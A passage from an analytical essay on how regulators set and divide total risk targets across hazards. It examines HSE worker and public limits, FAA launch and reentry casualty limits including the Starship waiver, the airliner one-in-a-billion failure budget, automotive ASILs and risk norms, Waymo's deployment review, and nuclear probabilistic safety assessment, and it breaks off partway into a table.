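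They propose deriving the target for a worker from HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. The company first divides the limit by ten, to leave room for about nine other accidents that could kill the same person, which gives 1 in 10,000. It then takes the midpoint between this figure and 1 in a million, counting in factors of ten, so the target for the scenario is 1 in 100,000 a year. A company that wants less to prove afterwards can aim for 1 in a million.

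The first step is common across the industry, but the number ten is a convention. A company that stopped there, with a target of 1 in 10,000 per scenario, would exceed the worker limit if it had eleven scenarios at the target. With the second step, it would take more than a hundred. Under the stricter option, ten scenarios at 1 in a million each add up to 1 in 100,000, ten times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The consultants divided the upper limit by ten but not the lower one, so a plant could show that every scenario is broadly acceptable even when the total is not.

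Stanley and colleagues admit that the tenfold cut will often not fit a particular site, but defend it on the grounds that most risk assessments are cautious and imprecise. That is reasonable for a small plant, but a large refinery may have far more than ten scenarios that could kill the same operator. Their derivation also makes no allowance for everyday accidents such as falls. A better approach, which they attribute to a 2012 article by Baybutt, is to add up the frequencies of all the scenarios that could affect a given location, so the company doesn't have to assume how many there are.

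Working out who is most at risk also takes care, because each person's risk depends on how many people share the job as well as how many would die. In one of the consultants' examples, an accident kills six of the thirty operators who share the work across five shifts, and four of the site's eight maintenance technicians. If the accident happens once in 10,000 years, each operator's risk from it is 2 in 100,000 a year and each technician's is 5 in 100,000. The operators may still have the higher total risk, because they face more of the site's other hazards.

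The manager of the test complex did the same calculation, dividing a job's risk by the number of people who share it. This is a sound way to estimate a real person's risk, but the lower figure is a poor reason to leave out a safeguard.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets targets for both single accidents and a person's total risk, instead of deriving one from the other. Each target in its safety assessment principles has a basic level, which it expects sites to meet, and a stricter objective. For any single accident that could give someone on the site a radiation dose above 2 sieverts, which can be fatal, the basic level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in a million a year. The same figures apply to the total risk of death that accidents at the site pose to any one worker or nearby resident. A site could therefore have ten possible accidents that each met the single-accident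 target and still miss the target for total risk. Because it sets both targets, the regulator doesn't have to guess how many accidents are possible at a site, but the operator has to analyse all of them.

### When several employers expose the same person

HSE's limit works best when one organisation controls everything that might kill the person. Suppose a contractor divides each week between three companies' sites and faces a yearly risk of death of 4 in 10,000 from each. The total, 1.2 in 1,000, is over the limit, but each company's contribution is under it, and no company is responsible for the other two sites.

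Companies can solve this problem by using the hypothetical person properly, which means each site should assess the risk to someone who works there full time. If a contractor spends a third of the week at each of the three sites, a full-time worker at any one of them would face three times the contractor's risk there, or 1.2 in 1,000, and all three sites would exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000. If every site keeps its full-time worker below that limit, a contractor who splits one normal working week between them will be below it too. Someone who works two full-time jobs could still exceed it.

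This doesn't help people whose exposures overlap. A family living between two chemical plants is exposed to both all day. If each plant gives a family member an 8 in 100,000 chance of dying in a year, both risks are below the public limit, but their total of 16 in 100,000 is above it. The law makes each company responsible for its own work, so neither has to add the two risks.

A company can also lower its own risk figure by moving risk elsewhere. HSE gives the example of a site that stops storing a dangerous substance in bulk and keeps it in drums instead. The neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums face more risk, and the company must count that increase against the benefit. It must count the increase only to the extent that it controls the added risk, so risk moved to another firm's employees may be left out.

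Radiation protection has a partial solution. In the UK, workers who do radiation work at other employers' sites have a passbook that records their total dose as they move between sites. This is possible because a badge can measure the dose. A similar record of a contractor's accident risk would contain only estimates, made by different companies with different methods, because nobody can measure that risk.

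### Accidents that kill many people at once

An accident that kills one person and an accident that kills a hundred can pose the same individual risk. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of releasing a toxic cloud that kills everyone downwind, and fifty people live in each of eight directions from the plant. If all eight wind directions are equally likely, each resident's risk is 1 in 16,000 a year, which is below the public limit. But the chance of an accident that kills fifty people is 1 in 2,000 a year.

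HSE has a separate criterion for such cases. An accident that kills fifty or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, so the plant exceeds the limit by a factor of two and a half. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable after improvements. The criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", for example all the chemical production and storage that one company controls within a site boundary, so a company can't meet it by assessing each tank separately.

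The criterion is a single point, so limits for other numbers of deaths have to come from a line drawn through it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for sites with major accident hazards, used a line on which the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit would then be 1 in 100 a year for accidents that kill at least one person, and 1 in 10,000 a year for those that kill at least a hundred. Stanley and colleagues derive a second set of scenario targets from this line. At an existing plant, an accident that kills one person should happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and one that kills ten no more than once in 100,000. The targets for new plants are ten times stricter. None of these targets change when a company spreads the work over more people, which is one reason the consultants prefer them to individual risk targets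 at major hazard sites.

The criterion had little legal force, though. According to the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were unacceptable only because of the number of people who might die. HSE asked companies to take affordable measures voluntarily, and hoped that safer plants would eventually replace the old ones. In a firmer note, HSE tells inspectors to consider individual risk and the risk of multiple deaths separately, and to require any measure that either assessment shows to be reasonably practicable.

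The nuclear regulator also has a target for large accidents. The total chance that accidents at a site cause a hundred or more deaths should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in 10 million. The target covers the whole site, so an operator with several reactors there has to add up their risks. American rules for rocket launches likewise limit both each person's risk and the expected number of casualties.

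## One limit for all the hazards of a rocket launch

A rocket failure can hurt people on the ground in three main ways. Debris can hit them or explode where it lands, propellant can escape and form a toxic cloud, and the blast from an explosion can shatter windows far away. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, limits the collective risk from these hazards, measured as the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public.

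Until 2016 the FAA set a separate limit for each hazard, of 30 expected casualties per million launches. It then replaced all three with a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ on their sum, or 100 per million. (Collective risks below are in expected casualties per million launches or reentries, unless the text gives another unit.)

### How the FAA came to add the hazards up

The FAA took the figure of 30 from the US Air Force in 1999 and at first applied it only to debris. In 2000 it proposed a limit of 30 for all three hazards together, but commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA still considered a single limit ideal, but it had no launch history to justify a higher one, so in 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit of 30. A launch could then carry a total risk of up to 90.

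The FAA had also doubted that the hazards could be added together. Flying glass and toxic gas injure people in different ways, and analysts made different cautious assumptions about each. They might assume that everyone was indoors and exposed to breaking windows when they assessed blast, but that some of the same people were outside when they assessed toxic gas.

The FAA had answers to both problems by the time it proposed a single limit in the Federal Register (2014). Analysts counted only injuries rated "serious" or worse on a standard medical scale, so a casualty meant the same thing for every hazard. They could also make realistic assumptions about where people were. Even cautious assumptions would distort the total very little when most of the risk came from one hazard. A 2012 SpaceX launch, for example, had a debris risk of 98 to 121, a toxic risk below 10 and almost no blast risk.

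The Air Force and NASA both adopted a total limit of 100 in 2010. The FAA adopted the same figure in its final rule, *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016).

### A better measure and a looser limit

The table shows how four launches would fare under the old and new limits.

| Debris | Toxic release | Distant blast | Total | Three limits of 30 | One limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
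|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 31 | fails | passes |
| 29 | 29 | 29 | 87 | passes | passes |
| 90 | 9 | 50 | 149 | fails | passes |
| 92 | 9 | 50 | 151 | fails | fails |

Under the old limits, the launch with a total of 31 would have needed a waiver from the FAA, but the one with a total of 87, nearly three times as dangerous, would not. The single limit removes that inconsistency. It is also looser, because the three old limits added up to 90 and the new one is 100, so any launch that met the old limits also meets the new one. The FAA acknowledged this, and expected the change to save itself and the industry the cost of 38 waivers over ten years.

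The total of 149 passes because the FAA rounds the result to one significant digit, which turns 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ into 1 × 10⁻⁴. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risk, objected that this raised the limit to about 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. It called the difference between 100 and 149 "real and significant".

The FAA replied that its estimates were too uncertain to justify a second significant digit. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet valid methods gave estimates of its chance of failing on a particular flight that ranged from under 2% to over 4%. Expected casualties rise in proportion to that chance, so the choice of method alone could double the casualty estimate.

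The estimates are uncertain, but that doesn't explain why the FAA should round in the operator's favour. If an estimate of 149 could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true risk might be 75 or 298. Rounding doesn't avoid fine distinctions either, since a launch at 149 passes and one at 151 fails. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which rounding would have turned into an effective limit of 95. The FAA rejected this as too precise, although it has only one significant digit, like the FAA's own limit. The FAA had a point in relative terms, because the step from 9 to 10 is about 11%, while the step from 1 to 2 is 100%. But it could have required the unrounded estimate to be no more than 100.

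The evidence for choosing 100 was also thin. The Air Force raised its limit after more than 5,000 launches under the old one. If each had carried a risk of 30 in a million, the expected number of casualties across 5,000 launches would have been 0.15, so the absence of casualties would have been unsurprising even if the true risk was several times higher. The FAA's record is weak evidence for the same reason. According to its *1000 Commercial Space Operations Fact Sheet*, no licensed or permitted operation has killed or injured a member of the public, but a thousand operations at today's limit would produce only 0.1 expected casualties.

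ACTA made a similar point about the few missions that had flown under waivers. The FAA answered that it was relying on the judgement of the Air Force and NASA, not on those missions, and that the law let it regulate only as far as safety required. Blue Origin, a rocket company, wanted a limit of 1,000 because government reentries had received waivers up to that level. The FAA refused, partly because it thinks everyday limits should be lower than the risks it might accept in unusual circumstances.

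### Separate budgets for launch and reentry

When the FAA combined the hazards, it also set separate limits for launch and reentry. Before 2016, a spacecraft that returned to Earth had a single debris limit of 30 for both phases together. The FAA had earlier refused to set separate limits of 30 because they would have allowed a total of 60. In 2016 it gave each phase its own limit of 100, so a mission could carry a total risk of 200, though the reentry limit now included toxic releases as well.

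SpaceX's Dragon capsule had set the precedent in 2010. The combined risk of its launch and reentry was 47, but each phase was below 30. The FAA granted a waiver, mainly because Dragon would check its own systems in orbit before SpaceX decided whether to bring it down. That made reentry a separate decision, taken after the launch risk had passed. The FAA's notice in the Federal Register added that different companies might handle the two phases, and that launches and reentries generally endanger different people. A combined limit also had the odd effect that a rocket likely to fail during launch would lower the calculated reentry risk, since fewer spacecraft would get as far as reentry.

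These are good reasons to assess the phases separately, but they don't show that the mission as a whole should be allowed more risk. ACTA also pointed out that neither budget includes the risk that a spacecraft will break down in orbit and eventually fall to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed, but said it could license only deliberate reentries.

ACTA's other complaint was about individual risk. For rockets that fly only once, the FAA had kept a limit of one in a million for each of three hazards, so one person could face a total risk of three in a million from a single launch. For reusable vehicles, the limit was one in a million for the whole mission. The FAA did not fix this inconsistency in 2016, saying that a change was outside the scope of the rule.

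### What the current rule counts

Part 450, the FAA's newer launch and reentry regulation, now covers all licensing, as the FAA (2026) announced in March. Section 450.101, in the eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, limits the combined expected casualties from debris, toxic release and distant blast to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch, and separately to the same number per reentry from orbit. It also combines the three hazards for each person, whose chance of becoming a casualty may not exceed one in a million per launch or per reentry. This resolves ACTA's complaint about single-use rockets. But someone exposed to both the launch and the reentry of a reusable vehicle could now face a risk of two in a million per mission instead of one.

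The collective total excludes workers at neighbouring launch sites, who have a separate, higher limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and people in aircraft, whom operators protect by setting up hazard areas. The FAA considers any other type of hazard case by case.

Part 450 has a separate rule for accidents with severe consequences. An operator can meet it by being able to abort the flight, by demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough, or by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average *if it happened*. Under the last option, an operator can't use a failure's low probability to offset a large number of casualties.

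Counting more people under a fixed total makes the limit stricter. The *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), written by industry and government members of the FAA committee, criticises Part 450 for adding the risk to ships outside the launch and landing areas to the total without raising the limit. Some launches that the FAA would have approved under the older rules might now exceed the limit.

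### One Starship flight, two budgets

In 2024 SpaceX asked the FAA for two risk budgets for a single suborbital flight. On early test flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, the upper stage shut down its engines just short of orbit, on a path that led back through the atmosphere to the Indian Ocean. Because the vehicle never entered orbit, the FAA applied a single budget of 1 × 10⁻⁴ from liftoff to splashdown. If it had gone slightly faster and reached orbit, it would have had one budget for launch and another for reentry.

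The FAA granted the request that July, in time for the fifth flight. The waiver (Federal Register, 2024) allowed a risk of up to 1 × 10⁻⁴ before the engines shut down, 1 × 10⁻⁴ afterwards, and 2 × 10⁻⁴ in total. SpaceX also had to keep to a path on which any debris should fall in the Indian Ocean. The limit on the total equals the sum of the other two, but it would still matter if the FAA rounded as it did in 2016. Each phase could then reach 1.49 × 10⁻⁴, which adds up to 2.98 × 10⁻⁴, while the limit on the total would cap the risk at 2.49 × 10⁻⁴.

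The FAA mainly argued that the flight resembled an orbital mission but was safer. A Starship that broke down in orbit could later fall almost anywhere beneath its path. The FAA estimated that such a random reentry would carry 40 to 50 times the risk the limit allows, or about 0.004 to 0.005 expected casualties. Because the vehicle would stay just below orbital speed, SpaceX could be nearly certain where the debris would land. The FAA also had to find that the waiver was in the public interest, and cited a letter from NASA, which needs Starship for its Moon programme.

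The case against the waiver comes largely from the FAA's own reasoning in 2016. Sierra Nevada, another space company, had asked for separate risk budgets for suborbital flights. The FAA refused because the operator has no chance to reconsider between launch and reentry, and because a vehicle that doesn't reach orbit has to come down. Both points apply to these Starship flights. Unlike with Dragon, SpaceX accepts the launch and reentry risks in one decision.

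In comparing the flight with an orbital mission, the FAA also gave SpaceX credit for avoiding a risk that neither the launch budget nor the reentry budget would have included. Under Part 450, the launch budget ends when a vehicle enters orbit, and the reentry budget begins at the final health check before it leaves orbit. A breakdown between those points falls into the gap that ACTA had described. The comparison also assumes that SpaceX would otherwise have gone into orbit. If it would instead have waited until the whole flight met the ordinary limit, the waiver increased the risk to the public.

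Still, a strict reading of the rule would have given SpaceX a reason to burn its engines a little longer, reach orbit and gain a second risk budget, while exposing people to far more risk. The FAA's decision makes sense as a judgement that the flight was safer overall, but it is harder to defend as a claim that the flight consisted of two separate events.

### No limit on the year

Each of these limits applies to a single launch or reentry, so the total yearly risk can grow with the number of flights. The FAA (2026) counted 195 licensed launches and 9 reentries in the 2025 fiscal year, and forecasts between 282 and 507 operations in 2036. *FAA Licensed Launches Decline in FY2026* (SatNews, 2026) reported a fall the following year, but the government is planning for rapid growth. National policy calls for American launch ranges to have capacity for more than 1,000 launches and reentries a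 year by 2030, according to *The United States recorded 178 rocket launches in 2025* (Space Daily, 2026). *DOT Forms Space Task Force as Launch Forecast Reaches 10,000 a Year* (Ryan, 2026) reported a much higher forecast.

The table shows the expected casualties if every operation used its full allowance of 1 × 10⁻⁴. Real totals are probably lower, because the FAA expects risks near the limit mainly from relatively new vehicles.

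| Operations a year | Expected casualties a year | Average time per casualty |
|---|---|---|
| 204 (2025) | 0.02 | 49 years |
| 507 (high forecast for 2036) | 0.05 | 20 years |
| 1,000 (policy goal for 2030) | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 year |

The increase matters most to people who live near a busy launch site. Wall (2026) reported in *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year* that SpaceX has asked to raise Starship launches from South Texas from 25 a year to 456. The FAA is reviewing the request. At one in a million per launch, a resident's yearly chance of becoming a casualty could rise from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 2,200. That would exceed HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, although HSE counts only deaths. The 1 in 2,200 figure is the most that the individual limit would allow, not an estimate of the actual risk, but section 450.101 has no yearly limit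 that would prevent a risk that high.

None of the changes to the regulation listed in two recent announcements would alter the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ or add a yearly one. In October 2026 the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* listed mainly procedural changes, such as electronic applications. A month later, the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announced proposals on aborting flights and on severe accidents, with a major overhaul to follow in 2027.

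The FAA suggested to its Aerospace Rulemaking Committee that the whole industry could have a yearly risk budget, based on the industry's value to the country compared with other forms of transport. Each mission's limit would depend on its capability, such as how much it could carry to orbit. Starship should carry about 150 tonnes, roughly eight times as much as the older Atlas V. Under the present rule, eight Atlas V launches are allowed eight times the total risk of one Starship launch that delivers the same cargo. Some members were interested, but the committee could not agree on any approach. It asked the FAA to keep reviewing whether the existing limits were stricter than necessary.

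A limit per launch is much easier to administer, because a company can comply without knowing how often its competitors fly. It also lets the industry grow, and more launches bring more benefits as well as more risk. With a yearly budget, the FAA would have to divide a fixed amount of risk among companies. To keep the yearly maximum at its 2025 level with 507 operations, it would have to cut the average allowance from 100 to about 40 and decide which missions deserved more than average.

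## Dividing a total target among failures: airliners and automated vehicles

Engineers designing one part of an airliner, such as the rudder, need a risk limit they can apply without knowing the risk from every other part. To set one, aviation regulators chose a total risk for the whole aircraft, divided it among the failures that could destroy the aircraft, and gave each design team the resulting share as its limit.

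That share is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. It is among the best-known numbers in safety engineering, but the regulators describe one of the assumptions behind it as arbitrary.

### From one in a million to one in a billion

The calculation goes back to the certification of Concorde. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for aircraft manufacturers, gives the history. The same arithmetic appears in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for large aircraft.

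| Step | Rate per flight hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes | 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | The accident record |
| Serious accidents due to the aircraft's systems | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | About a tenth of the total |
| Target for all such failures in a new design | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | New aircraft should be no worse |
| Limit for each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | Assumes 100 such conditions |

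A *failure condition* is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all braking on landing, whatever combination of faults produced it. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

British officials originally meant to limit the total. Under the Concorde standard, all the catastrophic failure conditions could have a combined probability of no more than 10⁻⁷, and no single condition had its own limit. But checking the total meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft, which the FAA calls "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". The officials therefore assumed that there were no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and divided the target equally among them. EASA says the regulators "arbitrarily" assumed about a hundred because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until someone has analysed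 all its systems together.

The limit applies to a condition, such as losing the brakes, and not to each of its causes, so a manufacturer can't meet it by listing six causes separately. It has to count every combination of failures that leads to the condition, as the team with the nitrogen vault should have done. The FAA also stops manufacturers from averaging some risks over a long flight. Suppose a fault matters only during landing, and has a 5 in a billion chance of causing a crash each time. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would be within the limit. The FAA instead treats the risk per landing as the risk per hour, which puts the fault over the limit.

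### Three hundred conditions instead of one hundred

Limiting the probability of each failure condition keeps the total within the target only if the assumed number of conditions is right. The FAA can also accept a calculated probability up to three times higher than the limit, and sometimes more, as still "on the order of" one in a billion. The table shows how high the total could go.

| Catastrophic conditions | Total if each is at 10⁻⁹ | Total if each is at 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
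|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |

In this worst case, the aircraft's systems alone would cause almost as many serious accidents as the British officials had counted from all causes.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a type of airliner has 2,000 aircraft and each flies 50,000 hours in its life, for a total of 100 million hours. Over those hours, a single condition at the limit would occur 0.1 times on average. That fits the FAA's definition of *extremely improbable*, a condition that nobody anticipates will occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. But a hundred such conditions would cause ten accidents on average, and three hundred would cause thirty.

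Neither regulator's guidance requires anyone to check the total for a finished aircraft. The FAA asks the manufacturer to show that each catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, that no single failure can cause it, and that the manufacturer has dealt with faults that could stay hidden. The manufacturer also has to review its separate system assessments together, but only to confirm that each condition meets its own requirements. It could add up the probabilities for its own purposes, but the sum would be incomplete because the FAA lets manufacturers clear some simple, conventional systems on engineering judgement, without calculating a probability.

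This does not fit easily with the original purpose. The Joint Aviation Authorities, which set European standards before EASA, wrote in *System Design and Analysis* that the goal was an acceptable level of safety for the whole aircraft, considering every failure condition of every system. The FAA now says its figures are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

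The FAA has much better evidence for airliners than for rockets. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, enough to show whether their systems cause serious accidents far more often than once in 10 million hours. No service record could confirm that one failure condition on one type of aircraft occurs only once in a billion hours. The total is therefore easier to check against experience than the figure for a single condition, but only after people have flown on the aircraft.

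### Why the sum may be small, and what it leaves out

Most conditions probably fall well below the limit. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so designers have to provide backups, which they can only add in whole units. Suppose one control channel fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent channels would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the permitted rate.

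Analysts also make cautious assumptions. For example, they usually assume that an aircraft that can land in very poor visibility always does. If 300 conditions each had a true probability of a tenth of the limit, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁸, well within the original target.

Other factors raise the real total. Both regulators consider it infeasible for now to estimate the probability of crew or maintenance errors, and the JAA took the same view of software errors. Manufacturers control software errors through disciplined development and testing, which doesn't produce a probability to add to the total. The arithmetic for the two control channels also assumes that no common cause can disable both. The calculated total excludes some dangers, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing, because separate rules cover them.

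The regulators also never made an assumption about how many *hazardous* conditions, the next category down, an airliner would have. Each of these could kill a passenger and may have a probability of up to about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, so a single one at its limit is as likely as all hundred catastrophic conditions combined.

Integration makes catastrophic conditions harder to count. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that updated the requirements, notes that aircraft systems are much more integrated than when the agency set its criteria in 1970. If one computer serves the displays, the brakes and the engines, several faults that would be minor or major alone may together be catastrophic. Twenty lesser conditions form 190 pairs. Most pairs will be harmless, but analysts have to look for the exceptions, and each one they find lengthens the list. But a failure of the shared computer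 may contribute to several catastrophic conditions at once, and adding those up would count the same crash more than once.

The new rule made the criteria more consistent between systems, so that fewer hazards fall into gaps between requirements. The figure of 10⁻⁹ stayed the same, and it is now also used for aircraft that the British did not have in mind when they chose it. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that EASA applies it to catastrophic failures in one category of vertical take-off aircraft. These aircraft are new, so the calculation cannot start from decades of accidents, and they may have far fewer than a hundred catastrophic conditions, or more than a hundred.

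### Rating a car's hazards one at a time

Carmakers usually rate each hazard separately instead of starting from a total. They use ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the procedure. Analysts consider a malfunction, such as unintended braking, in a particular driving situation. They score how often the vehicle is in that situation, how badly people could be hurt, and how hard it would be for an average driver to avoid the harm.

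The sum of the three scores gives the *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL. The highest level, ASIL D, requires the most risk reduction, while the mildest hazards need only ordinary quality management (*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, 2024).

A higher ASIL brings stricter requirements for the development process and the hardware, but it isn't a share of a total risk target. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 26262 doesn't give the criteria for acceptable risk behind its levels or say how much engineers must reduce the risk. The requirements for each ASIL D hazard are the same whether a car has four of them or forty.

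Scoring by situation also lets analysts split a hazard. Situations that take up more than 10% of driving time get the highest exposure score. Suppose wet roads account for 16%, and an analyst divides them into day and night, at 8% each. Each half's exposure score is one lower, so one ASIL D hazard becomes two ASIL C hazards. The standard warns against defining situations so finely that the ASIL drops inappropriately, but analysts have to judge what is too fine.

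The method is even harder to apply to automated driving. There is no driver to avoid the harm, and the car can hit someone even when every component is working as designed, because the software wrongly predicted what a pedestrian would do.

### A budget for each class of harm

In 2020 Warg and colleagues proposed the *Quantitative Risk Norm*, which restores a limit on total risk. It starts with a maximum frequency for each class of harm, such as deaths or serious injuries. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) expresses the same limits as a minimum average time between accidents of a given severity.

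Engineers then list the types of incident that could cause harm, such as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Each type uses up part of the budget for each class. Let *f* be the frequency of an incident type, and *s* the share of those incidents that cause a given class of harm. With *n* incident types, the vehicle must satisfy

f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ ≤ F

where *F* is the maximum frequency for that class. The inequality must hold separately for every class, each with its own shares and its own *F*.

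Suppose a vehicle may cause at most 10 deaths and 100 serious injuries per billion hours of driving. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Incident type | Incidents per billion hours | Share that kill | Deaths | Share that seriously injure | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian at high speed | 10 | 40% | 4 | 50% | 5 |
| Hits a pedestrian at low speed | 200 | 1% | 2 | 20% | 40 |
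| Hits another vehicle | 300 | 1% | 3 | 15% | 45 |
| **Total** | | | **9** | | **90** |
| **Limit** | | | **10** | | **100** |

The vehicle passes, with a tenth of each budget left for incident types that nobody has thought of. If collisions with other vehicles rose to 400, deaths would reach the limit of 10, but the vehicle would fail because serious injuries would exceed their limit, at 105. Splitting low-speed pedestrian collisions into day and night makes no difference, because both groups still count towards the total.

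Engineers can also use the frequencies to work out how well the vehicle has to perform in each encounter. The table allows one high-speed collision with a pedestrian in 100 million hours. If a pedestrian steps into the vehicle's path once every 10 hours in a city, the vehicle can hit at most one in 10 million of them at high speed. On a motorway, where that might happen once in 1,000 hours, it could hit one in 100,000 and still meet the limit. A vehicle that can't yet meet the limit can drive more slowly where someone might step out, which makes a collision easier to avoid and less severe.

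The airliner rule gives every failure condition the same share, whether it is easy or hard to prevent. Under the risk norm, engineers can give a larger share to incidents that are hard to prevent and smaller shares to others. But someone has to keep the whole sum up to date and defend the estimates in it. The list must also cover every kind of harmful incident without overlaps, which is hard to achieve on public roads.

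*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) allows engineers to accept a hazard without any safety measure if its risk would be a small fraction of the overall limit even if the vehicle behaved dangerously every time the relevant situation arose. This is sensible as long as the engineers still add up those fractions.

### Safer than human drivers on average

For automated vehicles, the total risk target is usually based on human driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two versions. A *positive risk balance* requires the automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. GAMAB, a French acronym, requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. In either case, analysts estimate the vehicle's risk by adding up the expected harm from every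 scenario it may meet.

An average like this can hide an increase in risk for one group. Suppose human drivers would kill ten people over a certain distance, seven in vehicles and three on foot. An automated fleet covering the same distance kills two in vehicles and six on foot. Deaths fall from ten to eight, so the fleet passes, but pedestrians are twice as likely to die, and many of them will never ride in it. The fleet could also pass a risk norm whose classes depend only on the severity of the harm. A separate limit for pedestrians would reveal the increase in their risk.

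*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that European and UN rules both take human driving as the baseline, and that it is unclear how developers should address concerns beyond net accident statistics. The average still deserves a good deal of weight. Keeping the fleet in the example off the road would result in two more deaths over that distance, and a rule that automated vehicles must be at least as good as people in every situation might keep out vehicles that are far safer overall.

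### How Waymo decides

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, assesses both its fleet's overall collision rate and how its software handles particular situations. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that the company reviews before deploying a new version of its system. Waymo predicts the fleet's collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a benchmark from human driving. It also tests the software in conflicts that other road users start, and compares the outcome with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo needs both because the fleet-wide rate shows whether the overall risk is acceptable, while judging single events keeps any one scenario from adding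 an unreasonable amount to that risk.

Waymo's tests of particular situations still involve some averaging. Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so the software can do worse than the model driver in one scenario and make up for it in others in the same group. Broader groups leave more room for this. However, Waymo groups encounters with pedestrians and cyclists separately from encounters between vehicles, and has another criterion for these road users, so it would have a good chance of detecting the problem with the fleet that killed more pedestrians.

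The twelve criteria don't produce a total. Some yield collision rates, while others yield test scores, the number of unresolved issues or the percentage of planned analyses that engineers have finished. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative sum of risks from such different sources is "not currently achievable". Instead, a committee of senior leaders weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No criterion formally outranks the others. A single failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked deployments.

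Waymo is open about this, but outsiders can't check the result because the paper leaves out the targets. The company fixes its targets before each review, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the software, but the same board approves both the targets and the release. According to Waymo (2025), companies had not agreed on how to show that an automated vehicle is ready, so outsiders have no industry standard to use instead.

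The board also caps the miles the fleet may drive and divides them among cities. Suppose a version of the software causes one serious crash per 50 million miles (again an invented figure). The expected number of serious crashes is then 0.2 under a cap of 10 million miles and 2 under a cap of 100 million. Limits per flight hour or per launch allow the total to grow with traffic, whereas a mileage cap holds it down for as long as the company keeps the cap low.

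## Whole-plant risk goals in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers estimate how often each possible accident would damage a reactor's core or release radioactive material, then add up the frequencies for the whole reactor. This method is called *probabilistic safety assessment*, though Americans usually call it probabilistic risk assessment. By contrast, a manufacturer can certify an airliner without adding up the risks from all its catastrophic failure conditions.

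According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for estimating the accident risk of ordinary water-cooled reactors before the agency published its *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Since 1986 the NRC has also had safety goals to compare with a plant's estimated total risk, although a plant can miss them and keep its licence.

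### A plant with three ways to fail

An assessment starts with *initiating events* that disturb a running reactor, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each event, analysts draw an *event tree*, which branches at every safeguard depending on whether it works. Each path through the tree is an *accident sequence*, and some sequences end in core damage. Analysts use fault trees to estimate the chance that each safeguard fails.

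Take a miniature plant with only three initiating events. (All its figures are invented.) It loses power from the grid about once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start. Each has a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail separately is 0.25%. The fault tree also shows that they share a fuel tank. Bad fuel has a 0.05% chance of stopping both, which brings the total to 0.3%. Without the diesels, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until the grid recovers, but the pump fails one time in five. The yearly frequency of this sequence is

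0.02 × 0.003 × 0.2 = 0.000012

or 12 in a million. The table gives the results for all three initiating events.

| Initiating event | Times a year | Chance that the safeguards fail | Core damage, per million years | Chance of a large early release after core damage | Large early releases, per million years |
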